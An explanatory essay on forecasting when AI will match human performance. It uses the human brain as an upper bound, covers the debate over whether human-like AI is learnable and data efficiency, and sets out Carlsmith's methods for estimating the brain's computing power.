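# The human brain as an upper bound in forecasts of when AI will match human performance

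## The brain as an existence proof

Forecasts of when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive often begin with the human brain. The brain is an existence proof, meaning a working example that shows something can be done. It is a physical object that does all human thinking, yet it runs on about 20 watts and learns from the experience of a single lifetime. Forecasters argue that a machine with comparable resources could perform the same tasks, so AI should match people at a task by about the time developers can afford those resources. That date is an upper bound, meaning that AI should match people no later than that and may well do so sooner.

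Karnofsky (2021) notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a person can tell whether a photo shows a dog or a cat with about a second of thought. Yet it is hard to write down step-by-step instructions for the task. A forecaster who had never seen a program do it, and had no idea how to write one, could still reason that one second of one brain's work is enough. The forecaster could not work out from this alone when anybody would find a way to do the same on a computer.

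The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in 1988, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which the research institute Epoch AI summarised in 2022, added the cost of training an AI system and gave the approach its current name, "biological anchors". The method appealed to all of them because it does not require measurements of progress on the task in question.

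Extrapolating from past results, the obvious alternative to using the brain as an existence proof, requires some results to start from. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the better guide for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do at all. His best evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could and could not do then. The table does not include programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension. A forecaster in 2016 would have had no trends to extrapolate for the abilities that people cared most about nine years later, even though human brains already had all of them.

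### Counting computation

Forecasters need a common unit to compare a brain with a computer, and they usually choose the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. Forecasters measure the total amount of computation in FLOP and its rate in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Because the numbers are so large, they compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10¹⁷ is two orders of magnitude above 10¹⁵.

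Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. For comparison, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a chip that cost around $10,000, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion. FLOP/s doesn't measure how much memory a computer has or how quickly it can move data in and out of that memory, and both also matter.

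Running compute is the FLOP/s that a machine needs to perform a task once the program exists. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce the program by machine learning. In the dog-and-cat case, developers start with a neural network, which is a program full of adjustable numbers that are initially random, and feed it something like a million labelled photos. After each photo, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right answer a little more likely next time. Each try requires running the network, so a program that takes a lot of compute to run also takes a lot to train. Training can also require a very large number of tries. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games.

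Developers also learn to get more out of the same hardware. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) cites recent growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for the physical compute in the largest training runs and 3.0-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grew nearly elevenfold a year, so a forecast based only on hardware would have missed much of the growth.

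### Five premises

A forecaster can use these terms to state the full argument. Let T be any task, from sorting photos to writing a scientific paper.

1. The brain does task T with resources R.
2. A machine with an equivalent of R could do T.
3. Developers can find the program that does T, at a search cost S.
4. R and S become affordable by year Y.
5. Nothing else, such as a lack of data, a lack of test environments, or the law, holds the work up after Y.

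If all five are true, AI does T by about year Y.

For any task that people actually do, premise 1 is hard to dispute, and the only difficulty is estimating R. Erdil lists four things that together should be enough for any cognitive task. Three belong under R: the compute needed to run one brain, the computation a brain performs over its first thirty years, and as much data as a person takes in while learning. The fourth, a learning algorithm that somebody can discover, belongs under S. For humans, evolution did the searching, and each child inherits the result in its genome.

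Premise 2 is a claim about what computers can do in principle. It doesn't depend on a particular design or on anyone knowing how to write the program.

Most of the doubt should be about premise 3. Each time Carlsmith gives his estimate, he warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Machine learning makes this difficulty easier to estimate than it was for Moravec. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly, so part of S becomes a quantity of FLOP that a forecaster can estimate. But someone still has to find a kind of network and a way of training it that will learn T at all. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a condensed version of Cotra's argument, explicitly assumes that AI labs will not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. Even good measurements of the brain could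 not confirm this assumption, because it is about engineers.

For premise 4, a forecaster projects how fast computing will get cheaper, how much developers will pay for one training run, and how quickly algorithmic progress will reduce the cost of that run. The forecaster then looks for the year in which developers can afford the computing required.

Premise 5 of the condensed version assumes that compute will be the main bottleneck. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky thinks it probably is not the only one. Suitable training data and practice environments may be extremely hard to get for some crucial tasks. For example, showing a network a million photos is much easier than giving it a million attempts at running a laboratory. Some tasks may also resist learning by trial and error, however many tries a developer can pay for.

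### A bound on a resource and a bound on a date

Premises 1 and 2 limit how much of a resource T requires, but they don't imply a date. An equivalent of R is enough for T, so the minimum needed is R or less. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* uses the brain in this way, as an upper bound on the computation that human-level AI needs. This bound was as true in 1950 as it is today, so it could not have helped anyone in 1950 predict when human-level AI would arrive.

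A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 20 watts is enough for human thought, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses this example to argue that comparing the resources of brains and machines can't tell us when AI will arrive, because the two use computation as differently as they use energy. The example is decisive against anyone who stops at premise 2, but weaker against someone who defends the other three, because a shortage of 20 watts never held AI back and a shortage of compute apparently did. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the successful methods of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) decades earlier, but that these became competitive only when researchers got more computing power.

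Still, a forecast that relies on the resource alone can fail. The computing power that Moravec had expected by about 2010 arrived in 2008, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, but human-level AI did not. Similarly, Erdil wrote in March 2025 that on most tasks developers could already match the brain's running compute, its lifetime training compute and its data. He took the absence of superhuman AI as evidence that their algorithms remained inferior to the brain's in many domains, which in the terms above means that developers had R but still lacked S.

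The argument for a date needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each premise, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that AI does T by year Y is at least this high, because the premises describe one sufficient route and developers may find another. For example, somebody might discover a program that needs far less than R, and AI could then do T before Y even if the forecaster was badly wrong about the brain's resources or their price.

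### Enough bricks and the fewest bricks

Carlsmith explains the resource bound with an analogy to building a bridge. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The only such bridge they know of is the old one. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks, and if there are 100,000, then 100,000 are enough. The minimum is no higher than that, but the count doesn't show how much lower it might be, because the builder has studied one example and has not worked out the theoretical limits of bridge-building.

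The amount of computation that is enough for a task can far exceed the minimum, as the dog and the cat show. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP in one second. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies images, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, according to Carlsmith, or about a millionth as much. This comparison favors the network, because the brain also does many other things in that second, and such networks work from smaller images, know fewer categories and fail on some pictures that people find easy. But even if a fully human-level classifier needed a thousand times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, the brain's one-second total would still be a thousand times more than the classifier needed.

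The brain works with cells and chemical signals, so someone trying to match it with a computer is more like a builder looking at a steel bridge and planning one in bricks than a builder copying a brick bridge. Carlsmith thinks there is no clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, and he has the same objection to talk of the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain. He asks instead how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the same job. Premise 2 uses "an equivalent of R" only in this sense.

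The steel bridge also shows the difference between a hard and a soft upper bound. The true value cannot exceed a hard upper bound, such as 100,000 bricks when the old bridge is made of exactly that many. It could exceed a soft upper bound, but we would be surprised if it did. The bound becomes soft once the builder has to translate steel into bricks, because the translation may be wrong. Carlsmith's own cautious figure for the brain, 10²¹ FLOP/s, is also a soft upper bound. He thinks it unlikely, with a probability below 10%, that matching the brain takes more than that.

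Upper bounds on a date are even softer than those on compute, because developers also need a workable design, skilled people and permission to build. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train one giant model by brute force until it was transformative, meaning that it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI suggests treating this date as a soft upper bound on the arrival of transformative AI by any route, since brute force is unusually wasteful and someone may find a cheaper way first, though this assumes that brute force would work.

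How much confidence such a bound expresses depends on who states it. Karnofsky wrote that he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He explained that on most subjects he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered the figure to about 50% because he felt that claims of this kind carry a burden of proof.

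## What the brain shows to be possible, and what it leaves open

### Could a computer do what a brain does?

Premise 2 requires only that a machine do the same task as a brain, not that it work the same way. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sorting a list. Many different procedures will sort it, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people can carry them out.

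Someone who denies premise 2 therefore has to claim that something in the brain contributes to what people can do, and that no digital computation could reproduce its contribution even approximately. Pointing out that brains and computers are very different isn't enough. This is a strong claim, because the brain itself is imprecise. A neuron that receives the same input twice often responds differently, yet people still do arithmetic reliably, so their ability can't depend on getting every signal exactly right. Premise 2 would be false if human abilities depended on a physical process that no computer could even approximate, but nobody has shown that they do.

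A forecaster only needs to know whether a machine would do the task. Many people doubt that a computer could be conscious or truly understand anything, and they may be right, but this matters to the forecast only if consciousness helps people perform in a way that no computation could imitate.

Van Rooij and colleagues, who are among the harshest critics of forecasts of human-level AI, grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They object to the step from "possible in principle" to "possible in practice", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

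### Could anyone find the program?

Their argument against premise 3 is a mathematical theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to produce human-like AI by machine learning. They assume, in her favor, that she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, that her data contain no errors, and that she knows a suitable program exists.

Her data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. She draws them from a distribution D, which describes how people behave. Each situation is a string of n zeros and ones, and her program can be at most K symbols long. Of all possible behaviors B, only a subset Bₛ is human-like in situation s, so a program that picked at random would give a human-like response with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A that does slightly better:

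Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

If there are ten possible behaviors and two are human-like, chance is 20%, and a program that is right 21% of the time could be enough. She needs to succeed only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. An intractable problem takes time that grows faster than any such power. For example, when n is 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

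The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), in which x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

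The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behavior.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce one that clearly beats chance in at least one of the runs. If no short program beats chance, M can't produce one either.
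5. The best program's score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance, and quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind. They argue that such a system, which they call a "decoy", will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They apply the same conclusion to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each must handle an unlimited range of situations. In terms of the five premises, they accept that the program exists but claim that finding it would take more resources (S) than anyone will ever have.

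Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof changes the meaning of D partway through. Van Rooij and colleagues first use D to describe human behavior. In step 2, M receives samples from D, but D can now be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method could learn human behavior very well and be useless on those samples, and then step 4 would fail.

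For instance, y might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. No fast method could learn such a function. Human behavior is much more orderly. Someone predicting a chess player's next move can rule out most moves because the player follows the rules. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable, and van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behavior is one of them.

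He also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. If we replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the photos in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, every step of the proof still holds. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photos, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is trivial.

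Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behavior includes some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that this saves the proof, because people working on paper write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier problem. Most complicated algorithms that people follow are also published as code, which could be in the training data. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behavior can't be learned.

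Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. Children also provide some evidence against that claim, since they learn to behave like people within about twenty years. Evolution has already shaped the brains they start with, so they don't solve Ingenia's problem, but they do show that human behavior can be learned from a good enough starting point.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of starting point an inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn easily from photos because they look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Premise 3 then depends on whether engineers can find an inductive bias that suits human abilities as well as the brain's does. Guerzhoy accepts that they might never find one.

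### Meeting every limit at once

The brain achieves human performance within its limits on power, size, computation and experience all at once, so it is an existence proof for that combination. If a developer has as much computing power as a brain but uses methods that need far more data, the brain doesn't show that this computing power is enough.

Developers can make up for some of these shortfalls with money. If a machine uses a thousand times as much power as a brain, they can pay for the extra electricity. A shortfall in data is harder to make up for, because for some tasks the data don't exist.

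The gap in data is easiest to measure for language. Children learn their first language from 100 million words or fewer, while large language models train on trillions of words. That is at least 10,000 times as many. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words.

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child hears. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The latest full results are from the third round, in which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compared 32 models. This table shows average scores on language tasks, where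 higher is better:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with standard training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner on language tasks in each track | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. After training on 10 million words, it scored higher than GPT-2 did after training on 100 million. The better method therefore more than made up for having a tenth of the data, although the organisers chose GPT-2 as a deliberately simple baseline, and training it more carefully might have narrowed the gap. Progress slowed the following year, when no new entry beat GPT-BERT on 100 million words.

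Some of these models are good at grammar. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). On GLUE, which tests comprehension and inference, the small models did worse than both Llama and people. A separate study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

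Larger language models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but the organisers found that models trained on so little text couldn't do this reliably. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text.

Comparing words alone slightly favors children, because they also see and touch the things people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. The 2025 challenge let entrants add some of this, but it didn't help much. The best model that learned from a larger "teacher" model scored 54.4 on the language tasks, and the only new entry that trained on images as well as text scored 49.0. Charpentier and colleagues think the way they supplied the images may have hurt the models' performance, so this is weak evidence about how much sight helps a child.

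Children also have a head start from evolution. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), a paper on how language models relate to human reading, argues that when a model gets only a realistic amount of childhood input, its inductive bias largely determines what it learns. To match a child, engineers would therefore probably need to give a model a better starting point as well as better text.

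### Can extra compute replace data?

Developers might not need to match the brain's data efficiency if they can use more compute instead. The simplest way is to train on the same text repeatedly. In the 2024 BabyLM round, models trained for more passes over their text scored better. The organizers then limited entrants to ten passes, partly because children don't hear the same sentences dozens of times and partly because repetition favored teams with more computers. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, the standard tracks limit words and passes but not FLOP, so entrants can still use more compute on each pass.

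In 2025, however, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and average score in either of the text-only tracks. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the entrants used different methods, and a good method with little compute could easily beat a bad one with more. But the result gives no reason to expect compute alone to close the gap with children.

Compute is a much better substitute when a program can generate practice problems and check the answers. AlphaGo Zero didn't need records of human games, because it played against itself and the rules of Go determined who won. Programmers can also test code automatically. Nobody can automatically test decisions about running a school, and it may take ten years to find out whether one was good. Premise 5 is therefore much more likely to hold for Go and programming than for running a school.

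In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, an AI researcher who runs the company SSI, why people need so much less data than AI models. Sutskever first considered that evolution may have given us a large head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. This could help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He took this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

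Sutskever said that people's ability to learn this way is "a proof that it can be done". This is the same existence proof, applied to data instead of computing power, and it doesn't give a date either. He said he had ideas about the principle involved but wouldn't discuss them publicly. He also warned that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make human learning harder to reproduce.

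His argument about mathematics is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out a role for evolution. People may learn mathematics using much older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, which evolution could have shaped.

Sutskever also gave a reason to think that compute can replace some of this efficiency. Before an attempt ends, people usually have a sense of whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, immediately knows that something went wrong. Machine learning researchers call this kind of estimate a value function. Sutskever told Patel that a system without a value function could learn everything it could learn with one, only more slowly. If so, developers could use more compute to make up for the missing value function, provided that the system can practise as often as it needs to.

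### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity, its efficiency and our poor understanding of it are almost no evidence that human-level AI is difficult to build, although many people expect it to take a long time for these reasons. Evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient things even when a simple, wasteful design would work almost as well. If a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for transformative AI, our brains would still look the way they do, so we can't learn from looking at them whether such a network would work.

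Flight is his main example. Planes need wings and a powerful engine, but not feathers or flapping. Someone in 1900 who looked at a bird's wing might have thought that a flying machine would need both, as well as a fold in the middle of the wing. Planes are also much less subtle than birds, and make up for it with engine power.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the brain's complexity alone. It removes a reason for pessimism, but doesn't show that a simple design for AI exists. The Wright brothers needed more than a better engine. They also studied birds, tested wings in a wind tunnel and built a series of gliders, all of which would count towards S.

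Kokotajlo accepts that the pessimist's argument could work if the pessimist named a feature of the brain that AI probably needs and showed that developers probably won't have it soon after they have enough compute. Data efficiency is the best candidate, because developers still lacked it in 2025, when by Erdil's estimate they already had enough compute for most tasks.

Whether AI needs to learn as efficiently as the brain depends on the task. When a task comes with plenty of text or a reliable simulator, developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data, much as the builders of early planes could make up for wasted fuel by buying more. They can't do this when each lesson takes years of real experience. Planes have a similar limitation. More than a century after the Wright brothers, an airliner still can't land on a branch, even though it carries far more than any bird and flies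 much faster.

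## Estimating the computing power the brain uses

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists. The experts disagreed, and he warns that they may have favored lower figures than their fields as a whole.

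### Counting the signals between cells

Carlsmith puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. An event inside a brain cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A computer model that reproduced those signals could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that do most of the signalling. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a fibre that branches out to other neurons and meets them at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to produce its own spike.

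The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that neurons spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Multiplying these ranges gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

Many earlier estimates were higher because they assumed faster firing, in some cases 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. Researchers may also have overestimated the average because their electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons.

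The next step is to estimate how many FLOP each arriving spike needs. In the simplest model, each synapse has a strength, or weight, which the computer adds to a running total for the receiving neuron, using one FLOP. But at a real synapse, the effect of a spike changes over some milliseconds, and one earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure, to leave room for other complications. The synapses then need between 10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

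The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This might seem cheap, since the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. But the computer may have to update every neuron many times a second, even when no spikes arrive, so the cost depends on how detailed the model is and how often it updates:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
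|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a very simple function common in artificial neural networks | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns with two equations | 13 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to agree.

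People also learn while they perform tasks, so the running compute has to include changes to the synapses, though not the compute needed to develop an adult's abilities from scratch. Some of these changes are too rare to need much compute. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form, disappeared and grew over two weeks. Synapse strengths can change much faster. Simple learning rules need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change, and gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run one. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at most, but considers this one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

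He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. For example, neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, but releasing one packet may take about 400 spikes. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

Carlsmith's total ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The three budgets each reach 10¹⁷, so their upper ends add up to 3 × 10¹⁷, but the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. He started with one FLOP per arriving spike and then judged that another factor of 100 would cover the complications he knew about, so the three budgets are not independent estimates. The range is therefore only as reliable as his judgement about how much detail matters.

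### How much detail does a model need?

A small change in the assumptions can raise the estimate a lot. If the computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, even when no spike arrived, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at just one FLOP per update.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a model of individual molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying human brains into computers, most participants favored a level of detail that would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That range is well above Carlsmith's, but copying a particular person's brain may require much more detail than matching what people can do.

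In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues provided more specific evidence for a high figure. They started with a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. Doing so took a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith estimates needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed a network like this, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

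Most of the difficulty seems to come from the NMDA receptor, which lets current into the neuron in a complicated way. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these currents from the detailed model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough to reproduce its behavior.

Their result is a good reason to take high figures seriously, but it doesn't show that a computer needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. They think a smaller network might do as well. They also tried to predict the timing of individual spikes very precisely, and a person's performance may not depend on that precision. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system could do for anyone. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict but which nobody could use as one.

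Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a living neuron directly by training it to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of this size can. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons compute much more than the simple models assume. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith's employer, was very skeptical that a neuron could learn the task.

Counting parts can also give far too high a figure. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

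The brain may also use many parts for each useful step. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary in only about ten independent ways. If so, a model could represent groups of neurons with a few numbers. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it.

Carlsmith could not check his estimates against a working model. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doesn't think a lack of computing power was the main obstacle. But without such a simulation, nobody had shown which details a model can safely leave out, even for a tiny nervous system.

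### Scaling up from one part of the brain

In the functional method, a forecaster finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measures how much computation the computer uses for that job, and scales the figure up to the whole brain. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to decide how much of the brain's biological detail to model.

Moravec did this with the retina, the thin layer of neurons at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. It sends its results to the rest of the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the view. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, because people can't tell separate images apart when they come faster than that:

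10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain is up to about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith attributes this figure to Moravec, while *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts Moravec's 1988 estimate at 10¹³. This tenfold difference is no larger than the effect of scaling up another way. Scaling by the number of neurons gives 10¹² to 10¹³, and scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

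The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object is going, signaling when an expected flash of light doesn't come, and adjusting to different levels of brightness. More recently, researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that doing this for the whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

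These figures depend heavily on how many cells can share one network. A network trained on salamander retinas needed about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one cell's spikes for one second. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would take only about 10% more computation, because almost all the computation is in the early layers, which the cells share. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells but says he had no clear way to choose the number.

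The networks' task is also harder than that of Moravec's edge detectors, because they have to reproduce the retina's exact output rather than do something equally useful. Carlsmith treats the networks as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Giving them little weight seems right, because the researchers were trying to predict spikes accurately and had little reason to minimize the computing power the networks used.

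He also tried the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. His starting point was EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier that needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The rest of his middle estimate goes as follows:

1. Classifiers still made mistakes that people don't, so he assumed that fully human-level classification would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
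2. The visual cortex does much more than classify images, so he assumed that it devotes 1% of its capacity to this.
3. It contains roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so classification would take 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity.
4. Dividing 10¹² by these shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

With other assumptions for the first two steps, Carlsmith got results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". The share in the second step is especially doubtful, because brain regions don't have neatly separate jobs. In recordings from 307 neurons in the main visual area of monkeys, what the monkeys saw explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's own movements.

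### Limits on energy and communication

The limit method relies on a result in physics called Landauer's principle. When a computer erases one bit of information, it must give off at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least E = kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

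Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives a limit of about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, which he thinks would be precise enough to model synapses, and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with today's multiplication circuits.

This limits how many ordinary FLOP a machine can perform on 20 watts, but it isn't a hard upper bound on what the brain does, because the brain doesn't perform ordinary FLOP. In principle, a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. If the brain worked this way, an ordinary computer might need many FLOP for every bit the brain erases. Several of the experts were confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need to do the same job. Carlsmith found their arguments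 plausible, so he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit, which makes it a soft upper bound.

The fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, compares how quickly brains and computers move information. A computer that calculates much faster than it can move data leaves its processors idle. If the brain balances computation and communication sensibly, its communication speed gives some idea of how much it computes.

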